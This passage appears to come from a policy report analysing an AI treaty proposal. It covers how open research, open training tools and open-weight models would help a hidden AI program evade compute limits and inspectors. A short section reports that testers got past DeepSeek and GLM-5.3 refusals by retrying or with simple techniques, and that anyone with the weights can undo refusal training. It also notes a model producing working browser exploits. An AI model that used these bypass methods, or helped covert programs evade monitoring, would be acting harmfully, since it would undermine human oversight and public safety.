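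The estimates depend on what software progress consists of. New model designs spread easily, but much of the training data would stay inside the data center, so the figure for total transparency is well below 100%. The figure for filtered transparency is only 20 points lower, so governments would gain fairly little secrecy unless they also confined the researchers. In any case, the authors consider it extremely difficult to protect methods from the most capable spy agencies.

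Their main defense is to have fewer new methods to leak. A simple calculation shows how much that could achieve. If the leaders' software becomes ten times as efficient, its efficiency has doubled about 3.3 times. A hidden program that receives 67% of this progress gets about 2.2 doublings, which makes its own software 4.7 times as efficient. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Hidden program's gain if the leaders gain 10-fold | If the leaders gain 100-fold |
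|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7-fold | 22-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |

A hidden program would gain less if researchers published everything while progress was slow than if they kept some results secret while progress was fast. At any pace, confining the researchers would help it least. The calculation also leaves out anything the program invents itself.

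### Rules that outsiders can check

Under Plan A, regulators would have to decide how capable models may become each year, which algorithms to ban, and whether a line of safety research is worth the extra capability it would bring. The authors think that without more transparency, a small group of officials would make these decisions on the advice of company employees, who would be the only experts with up-to-date information and would have an obvious conflict of interest. Rival companies would judge each other better, because they gain from reporting a competitor's recklessness, but they would all be biased against industry-wide rules. If the research were public, anyone could write a risk analysis, and courts could check whether a regulator had acted reasonably.

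In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR, which independently evaluates AI models, describes how METR sought information from AI companies for a report on the risk that they would lose control of their models. METR's staff had to write their questions in advance, and each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a few people at METR could discuss the material, and new considerations came up as soon as they could talk to others. A friend of the researcher compared the process to a security audit in which the inspector never sees the building's blueprints and can only ask whether the owners know of any unlocked doors.

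This is good evidence that outsiders can't check much now, but it comes from someone whose job is to get more access. It also doesn't show that outsiders need total transparency. If governments let METR's staff into the guarded sites, filtered transparency would remove many of these obstacles for them, but not for anyone else.

The team's second main reason for openness is that it makes power harder to abuse. A company or government might secretly train a model to favor its own interests, and a public record of every step of training would make this much harder to hide. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, objects that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team replies that American and Chinese regulators would indeed ban some extremely dangerous research, but that the evidence behind each ban would be public.

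Public evidence may not settle an argument, however. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly, and a frantic debate begins about whether to allow it. A critic notes that the scenario includes no way to resolve such a dispute, short of the two countries destroying each other's data centers. A hidden program could already be testing the method during the debate.

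The authors list two drawbacks besides the leaks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehavior, because they couldn't hide the results. That would weaken the main argument for openness, since outsiders need those tests to judge whether a model is safe. Outsiders who bought computing time could run some of the tests, though. The authors also expect opposition from leading companies, whose competitors would catch up, and from much of the US government, which would be giving information to a rival. The METR researcher agrees that both would lose a great deal and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

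### Whether companies would stop racing

A company's unpublished methods are its main protection against competitors, so companies race to find better ones. The authors think total transparency would remove much of the incentive to race, because competitors would see each discovery immediately.

Their example concerns the way models reason. Reasoning models work through problems in written text, which researchers can read for signs of dangerous intentions. Reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read, which researchers call neuralese, might be more efficient. Many researchers would regret losing the readable text, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all told METR that they don't use neuralese designs, and outsiders mostly have to take their word for it. Under total transparency, each company would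 see whether the others had started, and would have to share any advantage it found. Under filtered transparency, a company could keep its advantage, and would have a reason to persuade regulators that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounded.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this overstated the effect, because a company that makes a discovery still gets to use it first. Another described a podcast on which someone told Romeo Dean, a member of the team, that researchers may be more motivated by publishing their advances than by keeping them secret. Google DeepMind and the early OpenAI more or less had to let their staff publish to attract them. Dean found this compelling and accepted that slowing algorithmic progress has to depend mainly on regulation rather than transparency.

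A third commenter raised a historical objection, arguing that most advances in AI came from researchers who gave their ideas away, including the Google researchers who published the transformer. Openness therefore reduces the reward for a discovery but lets more people build on it, and the paper doesn't measure which effect is larger. Dean's concession seems right, given how little evidence there is.

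Another commenter thought companies would either invest much less in research or switch to research that others couldn't use, for instance because it required the company's own data or hardware. One author called the lower investment "a feature, not a bug", since Plan A is supposed to improve AI mainly by adding chips. Switching to research that others couldn't use would also help, because a hidden program would struggle to use it for the same reasons a competitor would.

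### The motive to cheat

Publishing research makes a hidden program cheaper, because its staff have to invent fewer methods. It also reduces what the program can gain, because published methods give nobody a lead. A cheat could get ahead only by passing the agreed ceiling or through its own discoveries. Other countries would already know most of the same methods and have far more chips, so they could probably catch up quickly if they noticed. This should deter a state that wants a lasting advantage, but it would do much less to deter one that expects a few months with superintelligence to be enough.

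Fear of AI may not deter cheating either. One commenter thought that if the United States and China were both frightened enough to sign such a deal, neither would want a hidden program. Another replied that in simple models of two rivals, each always gains power by building a slightly stronger AI than would be best for both together. If the rivals think AI is more dangerous, they agree on a lower ceiling, but each still has a reason to exceed it. The first commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word anyway. The second agreed, but considered this a separate reason to comply, distinct from fear.

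*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether sharing discoveries can persuade a rival to hold back. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't build weapons with it. The paper models a race to develop technologies that benefit whoever develops them but spread the risks widely. In the model, the country that is behind sometimes agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries, and the agreement needs no outside enforcer. But when being first is very valuable, the agreement works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share, and a country that is close behind has little reason to give up.

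Total research transparency fits Stafford and Trager's bargain poorly. Their leader shares other discoveries, whereas Plan A would have companies publish the dangerous research itself. A leader can also stop sharing with a partner that cheats, but public research would stay available to everyone, including cheats. The United States and China would therefore have to rely on other threats and rewards, such as access to chips, a share of the wealth from AI, or attacks on data centers.

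Openness could also narrow the gap between rivals, which might make them race harder. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that race to deploy a dangerous military technology and can trade safety for speed. When the states learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart and harder if they find they are close. Total transparency would help countries that are behind catch up, so it would probably produce more close races. This risk applies mainly if the deal breaks down, since Plan A has a joint ceiling and inspectors to prevent a race.

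*Racing to Ruin*, a more recent paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, models two firms deciding when to stop a race that could end in a disaster that wipes out both. According to the summary in Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 468* (2026), each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Faster news of a rival's decision makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will soon follow, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, then restore it once detection is fast enough. With low trust, the firms always race until the disaster happens.

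Total transparency would quickly inform governments about declared data centers. It would also expose cheating there, because a company couldn't predict what thousands of outsiders might look for in its records. But it would reveal almost nothing about hidden sites, so a state that wanted to cheat would have more reason to do it there. The case for openness as a deterrent is therefore weakest for hidden programs, which also benefit from the published research.

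### If the deal collapses

One commenter said that Anthropic might create superintelligence today, but worried that if companies shared everything for years and the deal then failed, dozens of laboratories around the world might be able to. Another commenter thought it is fairly easy to monitor two leading laboratories, harder to monitor a dozen on three continents, and impossible to monitor thousands of companies with large data centers.

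The authors see much of this spread as a benefit because they want many companies in many countries to have similar AI, so that no small group can dominate the rest. They expect that inspectors could rule out hidden programs by 2040, but the objection concerns open competitors after an earlier collapse. They consider such a collapse about as likely as not.

Alexander gives reasons to take that possibility seriously. The American and Russian treaties on strategic nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and they expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The two countries could slow a new race by destroying each other's new data centers, as Plan A would allow, but the methods would survive. If many of the world's declared chips were gone, a hidden stock of 500,000 would also be a much larger share of the chips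 that remained.

Another commenter called for a plan that governments could change later, since there are plausible arguments both for publishing methods and for guarding them. Governments that start with filtered transparency can publish more at any time, but they can't withdraw what they have already published, which is a strong reason to start cautiously. The main drawback of waiting is that outsiders would see less while governments were writing the first rules, when their criticism might be most useful.

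A commenter also feared that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. The reply addressed the commenter's other objections but not this one. If the fear is justified, total transparency would help anyone with a downloaded model, as well as secret state programs.

### Punishing people who spread research

Some critics want the reverse of total transparency. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to punish researchers for spreading advances in AI, much as the United States has long restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. Only researchers with a security clearance would have access to advanced knowledge, and American and Chinese officials would always be present in each other's laboratories. The commenter admitted that if the United States merely kept research from foreigners,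 their governments would spend more on AI, so the United States and China would both have to take part. MIRI's proposals are somewhat similar, and *Article IX* of the treaty on the book's website would have each country penalize restricted research in proportion to the offense.

One of the authors replied that this would have some benefits, but that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and are usually bad for other reasons. The author was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to adopt them and someone found a way to limit the harm.

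Another participant asked what would happen if researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence and only the two governments knew. Both could probably hide a program better than anyone else, so both could secretly use the method. The commenter still preferred this to publication, but put the probability of human extinction within three years at 95%. The restrictions were meant to delay the discovery.

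The author and the commenter disagree largely about what the extra time is for. The author wants companies to keep building models under supervision, which makes it valuable for outsiders to understand the research. The commenter wants no new models at all and values public understanding mainly because it might lead people to demand a halt.

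## Training software, datasets and tools that anyone can download

A hidden program can download most of the software it needs to train a large model, along with trillions of words of cleaned text. Leading developers withhold other resources, mainly their own data and what they learned from failed runs.

### Software for training and running models

Every training run depends on a framework, the software that turns a description of a neural network into calculations on chips and works out how to adjust each weight. The most common is PyTorch, which engineers at Meta wrote and a foundation now maintains. DeepSeek built its training software on PyTorch, so a hidden program using PyTorch would start from the same base as one of China's leading AI companies.

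A large model also needs a training library, which divides the work among thousands of chips and keeps them in step. In October 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released a new one for mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by using only a few of their parts for each piece of text. According to *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026), Ai2 designed it for models with around a trillion weights, about thirty times as many as its largest Olmo 3 model, from 2025. The older version already reached 41% of the chips' theoretical speed while training a model with 32 billion weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), so 40% is a realistic figure for the hidden warehouse.

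Ai2's *OLMo-core* library relies on other free software. Its installation notes list PyTorch as a requirement, along with optional packages that speed up particular calculations or let chips train with less precise numbers. A hidden AI program that had to write all this software itself would need specialists in several fields.

Serving software runs a finished model for many users at once. A hidden program would need it to put thousands of copies to work as programmers or researchers. The best-known free option is vLLM, which had 1,969 contributors in December 2025 and received more than 950 changes in a single month, according to vLLM (2025). In 2026 vLLM reported that a service using its software ranked first in speed among 12 providers running the same large Alibaba model. At least for that model, the companies with private software had no speed advantage.

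### Data and tests

Raw web text contains many duplicates, advertisements and nonsense, which waste computation during training. Ettinger and colleagues removed much of this and published about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). They trained their models on a mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens from this pool. They also released their software for finding duplicates, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power.

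Nvidia publishes large collections of post-training material. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, the page for a repackaged Nvidia model with 74 billion weights, links to Nvidia's public datasets for pre-training and post-training. In November 2026 Nvidia added a chemistry dataset and instructions for using it in post-training. Nvidia presumably gains when more people can train models, because it sells the chips most people train on.

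Developers also post-train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its scores on tasks. This requires an environment, which consists of the tasks and software that responds to the model's actions and scores the results. On 1 December 2026 Ai2 released software that automatically generates search tasks and simulated environments. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research assistant with 4 billion weights that learned entirely in such simulations. That model is very small, and search is only one of many skills a developer would want to train.

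Free tests are useful to a team with few chips, which can use them to try out ideas on small models. Small models do so badly on hard tests that their scores look random, so a researcher can't tell whether a new method helped. Ettinger and colleagues gathered 23,000 scores from 70 models, grouped the tests that ranked models similarly, and dropped the noisiest. They also made an easier version that measures how much probability a model gives the correct answer, even when it would have chosen a wrong one. They used these tests to make decisions from experimental models with no more than a billion weights. A hidden program could sort good ideas from bad ones with less computation this way, though it would still have to check the good ones on larger models.

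### A complete recipe

Some developers release all the parts of a model together. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released the weights, data, code, tests, training logs and copies of the model from every stage of training. Training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, roughly 47 for pre-training and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $2.75 million.

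Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. If the work divided perfectly, the warehouse with 10,000 chips could repeat the whole project in about six days. The 16 chips that the draft would let anyone keep would need almost ten years.

Olmo 3 was the strongest model of its kind when Ai2 released it, and on several reasoning tests it came close to an Alibaba model of the same size. But it was well behind the best closed models, scoring 78% on the 2025 edition of a difficult American high school mathematics exam, while Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored between 91% and 94%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Closed models have improved a great deal since then.

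Public training recipes are also improving. In March 2026, Ai2 released a version with a different design that reached the same score on a general knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens (Ai2, 2026). A program that adopted it would need roughly half as much training computation, if the result holds for models larger than the 7 billion weights that Ai2 tested. Stanford University's Marin, the Swiss Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 also come with published training data, so a hidden program wouldn't depend on Ai2 alone.

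A hidden program would still need the chips. The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, an appeal for more American open models, estimates that leading in open models takes several clusters of at least 10,000 H100-class chips, and warns that many small projects can't replace a few concentrated ones. A program with a single warehouse could easily copy Olmo 3 but would struggle to produce the best open model of its day.

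### What leading developers keep

Developers released 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 without their training code, and only four with code under an open-source licence. In 2020 the two groups were about equal, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI chose the notable models by hand, so the count doesn't cover every model. It is also weak evidence of whether a hidden program can find a training recipe, because one good recipe is enough. However, developers don't publish recipes for the best models.

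Training data is even harder to get than code. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores large AI developers on 100 measures of transparency. The average score fell 17 points in a year, to 41, and companies did poorly on disclosing what data they used and how they obtained it. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release weights. A hidden program that studies their models therefore learns little about the data used to train them.

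Some of this data is private because companies pay for it. In May 2025 the *New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon for training. Other companies buy examples from specialists or build their own environments for reinforcement learning. Public environments usually cover work that a computer can check, such as mathematics or short pieces of code. Long tasks with no obvious right answer need someone who knows the subject to write them and decide what counts as success, which is expensive and hard to do with a small secret staff.

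AI systems can write some of this training data. The post-training data that Ettinger and colleagues published includes synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning, and Stanford HAI reports growing evidence that synthetic data works well in post-training. There is still no firm evidence that it can replace real text in pre-training.

No free source of user feedback is as large as what a company can collect from its customers. A hidden program without customers can get feedback only from its own staff, although if its purpose is AI research, theirs may be the most important feedback.

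There is also little record of failed runs. Ettinger and colleagues worked out their recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it quickly to the larger one, and their 56-day figure excludes any major experiments along the way. Even with a settled recipe, they had to repeat parts of post-training. In one stage they tried four learning rates, which set how far each correction moves the weights, using 256 chips for 36 hours on each. They say the theory, especially of reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped to predict the best setting. A program that changed the model's size or data would have to run such trials again.

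Ai2 has begun to publish more of this. Its Olmicro models, released on 30 November 2026, come in five sizes up to 2.7 billion weights and include shorter experiments with different designs. Researchers can take a half-trained copy and continue training it with another recipe to compare the results. But the models are tiny, and nobody has published the failed runs behind a leading model. Papers also omit much practical know-how.

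Freely available training software, datasets and tools are strongest for pre-training and weakest for post-training. Since recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, a program that relied only on free resources would probably fall further behind than one would expect from the quality of the software.

### What the software would cost to replace

The best-known estimate of the value of free software comes from Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, whose 2024 paper *The Value of Open Source Software* covers packages that companies used widely in 2020. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, sets out three of their results, which answer different questions:

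| Who replaces the software | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Programmers rewrite every package once | $4.15 billion |
| Every company rewrites each package it uses | $8.8 trillion |
| One supplier rewrites each package and sells it | $177 million |

Whitacre, a software developer, thinks the estimate in the trillions is misleading, because companies that lost free software would buy a replacement instead of each writing their own. The $4.15 billion figure is the closest for a hidden program, which would write the software once and share it with nobody. But the program would need only a small fraction of those packages, so even that figure is almost certainly too high for the general software it would use.

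The 2024 estimate is based on counting lines of code and converting them into wages with a standard formula. *Measuring Woody*, a study of a 2002 release of the Linux-based operating system Debian, uses an older version of that formula. It takes the number of lines in thousands, raises it to the power 1.05 and multiplies by 2.4 to get months of work. A program of 100,000 lines would take about 300 months, or 25 years of one person's time. For Debian's 105 million lines, the study arrived at nearly 27,000 years of work and $3.6 billion, almost as much as the 2024 estimate for everything it covered. Totals like these depend heavily on what the researchers include.

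These estimates are a poor guide to AI tools. The data predate most of today's software for training language models. Most AI researchers write in Python, but Python packages made up only $55 million of the total, compared with $803 million for Go, a language common in web services, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. Counting lines also undervalues a short piece of expert code that makes every chip faster. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) adds that the method ignores maintenance and non-technical work. The method also leaves out the value of datasets and of the computation used to test a recipe.

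Money may not be the main obstacle. About 3,000 developers created most of the value in the 2024 estimate, according to The Decoder, and a secret program couldn't easily hire people like them. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, make this less of a problem than it was in 2020. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that someone still has to choose, adapt, check and maintain free code, and asks whether agents now make that work cheap. If they do, a program could replace missing tools quickly and would lose little if new ones were withheld.

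### The cost of taking without giving back

Programmers who change a free package and keep the changes to themselves create a private fork. Each time the public version improves, they have to fit their changes into it again. If they had contributed the changes, the project's volunteers would have helped maintain them.

The Linux Foundation surveyed 567 organizations in November 2025. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports that they kept an average of 86 private forks and spent about 60 hours on each whenever a new version came out. The foundation put the total at 5,160 hours, or $258,000, per release. A hidden program that did this every month would spend about $3 million a year, roughly 1% of the price of 10,000 H100s. Even this small figure comes from a foundation that promotes open-source software and has reason to emphasize the cost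 of not contributing.

The respondents also estimated that using free software was worth 4.8 times what it cost them, and contributing to it 2.5 times. A hidden program would still get the benefit of using free software, but not of contributing to it.

AI software changes faster than most, which makes private forks harder to maintain. DeepSeek considered publishing the software that runs its models, but it was a heavily modified fork of a version of vLLM more than a year old, it depended on the company's internal systems, and DeepSeek had few people to maintain a public version. vLLM's developers replaced their original engine and deleted the last of the old code in 2025, so anyone whose private changes depended on that engine had to rewrite them or stay with an old version. DeepSeek still produced some of the best open-weight models of the period, so a capable team can manage with an aging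 fork despite the inconvenience.

Errors are a less predictable problem for a hidden program, because other users find bugs in the public code but not in the program's private changes. Some training mistakes make the model slightly worse without causing a crash. CFOtech Asia reports that two-thirds of the organizations in the Linux Foundation's survey said maintainers answered contributors' bug and security reports faster. Outsiders also find faults in finished models. Ai2 credits independent researchers with discovering unintended behavior and gaps in medical knowledge in its models.

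The program's choice of chips could matter more than any of this. Stanford HAI counted 191 notable models trained on Nvidia chips by 2025, 72 on Google's, and another 54 listed only under "other". Programmers tune free tools for the most common chips, and vLLM's first-place result came from Nvidia's recent Blackwell Ultra. A program with a stock of Nvidia chips could use these tools with almost no extra work. One with less common chips, or a mixture of several kinds, would have to write and maintain some of the fastest and most difficult code itself. Huawei's share of the world's AI computing power is small but growing, so free tools for its chips should improve. If a program had to keep the same chips for more than a decade, as the AI Futures Project assumes, new versions of the free tools would gradually stop supporting them, and its engineers would have to adapt each new method to old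 hardware.

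## What a downloaded open-weight model saves

A hidden program that uses free training software still has to do the training itself. If it downloads a finished model instead, it doesn't need the chips, electricity or data that were used to train that model. Its engineers can then retrain the model, distill it or use it as it is.

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows without monitoring, perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵ together. They would need about 25 years to repeat the training, or about ten under MIRI's more favorable assumptions about the chips. But the model's roughly 120 billion weights take up only about 60 gigabytes at half a byte each, so someone with a home connection of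 100 megabits a second could download them in under an hour and a half.

Downloading a model therefore gives its owner the benefit of computation that the treaty would forbid them to do themselves. The table below repeats the calculation for the hidden warehouse with 10,000 chips, and for two closed models. Epoch AI calls its figures for the closed models speculative.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
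|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Public | 5 × 10²⁴ | 25 years | 2 weeks |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Public | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 29 years | 17 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Secret | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 330 years | 6 months |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Secret | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 years | 4 years |

Downloading a model saves the computing for its final training run, which would take decades on 16 chips but only a few weeks in the warehouse. The warehouse's operator saves more than those few weeks, because downloading also avoids the experiments and failed runs that come before the final run, and the cost of collecting the data.

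A hidden program that downloads an open-weight model also benefits from the developer's methods, including any the developer never published, so withholding papers would not remove this advantage. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, although Grok 4 may have taken more than 80 times as much compute. Moonshot released its model half a year after Grok 4 and presumably had much better methods and data.

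### Training someone else's model further

Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, has built two of its own models on Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the first. Cursor chose the base model by testing candidates on programming knowledge and on predicting its private code, and by considering how efficiently each would run. It then continued pre-training the model, mostly on code, and finished with reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of the environment its customers use.

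The team also tested part of this recipe on a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba. It gave three copies different amounts of extra pre-training, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also did better on the tasks. A hidden program could test its own recipes on small released models.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, and less than two months later Cursor launched Composer 2, which used the model. Moonshot confirmed the reported use in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor had a commercial agreement and used another company's servers, but a hidden program would need neither.

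Composer 2.5 starts from the same base. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, it scores 69.3% on one public programming test and 79.8% on another, against 61.7% and 73.7% for Composer 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Composer 2.5 on both, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was far ahead on the first, at 82.7%. Cursor made these comparisons itself, taking its competitors' scores from their announcements. They cover only programming, the one skill Cursor was trying to improve.

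Cursor says that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into the company's own additional training. If the remaining 15% is the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, Cursor added about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The warehouse would need about 95 days for that work and another 17 to train the base, so downloading the base would save only about a seventh of the computing time. The estimate is rough because Cursor and Epoch AI may count compute differently, but a download replaces a smaller share of the work as a developer does more post-training.

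The compute Cursor added is also about 330 times the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft would allow for post-training an existing model. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in about six months but would need about 160 years to match what Cursor added. The limit could therefore work against someone with a few chips, but it would work against the warehouse only if inspectors found the building.

A good base model can also support several rounds of improvement. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company released three months earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Z.ai, another Chinese company, said that GLM-5.3 used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A hidden program can download these improved versions too, and so do less post-training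 of its own.

### Using the model as a teacher

Distillation works better when the program has the teacher's weights. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, then picks one. A program that buys answers from a company usually sees little more than the chosen tokens, but with the weights it can record all the probabilities, which contain much more information about how the teacher ranks the alternatives.

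Cursor used this method for a small part of Composer 2. It added layers that guess several tokens ahead, which makes the model answer faster, and trained them to reproduce the main model's exact probabilities. A program could train an entire model in a similar way, perhaps to get one small enough for a few chips or one with a design that suits unusual hardware.

Collecting ordinary answers from an open-weight model is cheap. In spring 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for its open-weight V4 Pro, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At that price, a billion tokens of worked solutions would cost about $3,500. A program that ran the model itself would pay only for chips and electricity, and no company would see its requests.

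In distillation, a student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do, so distillation alone is unlikely to produce a model better than the best released one. Its main use would be to fit a strong model onto fewer chips. Small models are already improving quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models, according to the list in its *Open-weight models*.

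### Putting copies to work

A released model may be most useful to a secret program as a replacement for the specialists it can't hire. Cursor has used earlier versions of Composer to install and check the software for new reinforcement learning environments, and a program with a small staff could do the same. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 did better than every other model, open or closed, on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running programming work. GLM-5.3 has also done difficult engineering outside AI research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

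A company that sells access to a closed model can watch how customers use it, suspend an account or change the model. A developer that releases a model's weights can't do this with the copies people download. People can run those copies on private systems that nobody monitors, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Even among American businesses, which use Chinese open-weight models widely, much of that use is hard to track, according to a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

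The model may refuse some work, but this is a weak obstacle. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by retrying a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also warns that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's refusal training. In any case, most AI research involves nothing that a model would refuse.

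Size is a more serious problem. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even a mixture-of-experts model needs all its weights available in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so at one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 35 of them. Sixteen H100s could not hold it even at half a byte per weight. Engineers could keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, but it would run much more slowly. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2, with 753 billion weights, would fill about ten H100s. The smaller gpt-oss-120b fits on one.

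The warehouse could hold at most about 285 copies of Kimi K3. Each copy can handle many tasks at once, so together they might do the work of thousands of programmers. But they would occupy every chip, leaving none to run the experiments they designed. The program would probably do better with fewer copies, or with a smaller model for routine work.

Released models also seem weaker at long tasks, which make up much of research. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, where it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step, then stalled, and overall got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence, because it has few such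 simulations and can't tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

### How far released models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two months to ten. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were published on 4 November 2026. At release, Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 days, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 175 days.

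Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the leading model on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, including the weeks when the best open-weight model was getting old. The lag averaged four months. This figure counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader unless the leader was clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average rose to six months. The gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11 points), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

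The choice of tests matters at least as much as the method. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. CAISI had fixed its set of tests in advance, and two of them used questions that developers could not have trained on easily, because they were not public:

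| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics competition | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing bugs in existing software | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | No | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles | Mostly no | 46% | 79% |

Training for public tests would explain much of this pattern. Some of it may simply arise because two models that both score above 90% on an easy test can't differ by much. V4 Pro also scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on hard security challenges that CAISI had assembled from a university's platform. CAISI's model of the results across all its tests implies that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

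Another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a similar split across 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind closed ones on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Estimates of the past gap also depend on the tests used. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* finds that no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, while Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind the best closed one.

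The gap also differs between skills. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months in a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about six months behind overall but only four in cybersecurity. AISI thinks the cybersecurity gap has narrowed, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in mid-2026.

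All these figures leave out closed models that outsiders can't use. Raschka says companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. If a company works with a new model for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model that seems four months behind the company is really seven months behind. Open-weight developers also have some private lead time, but Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks after announcing it.

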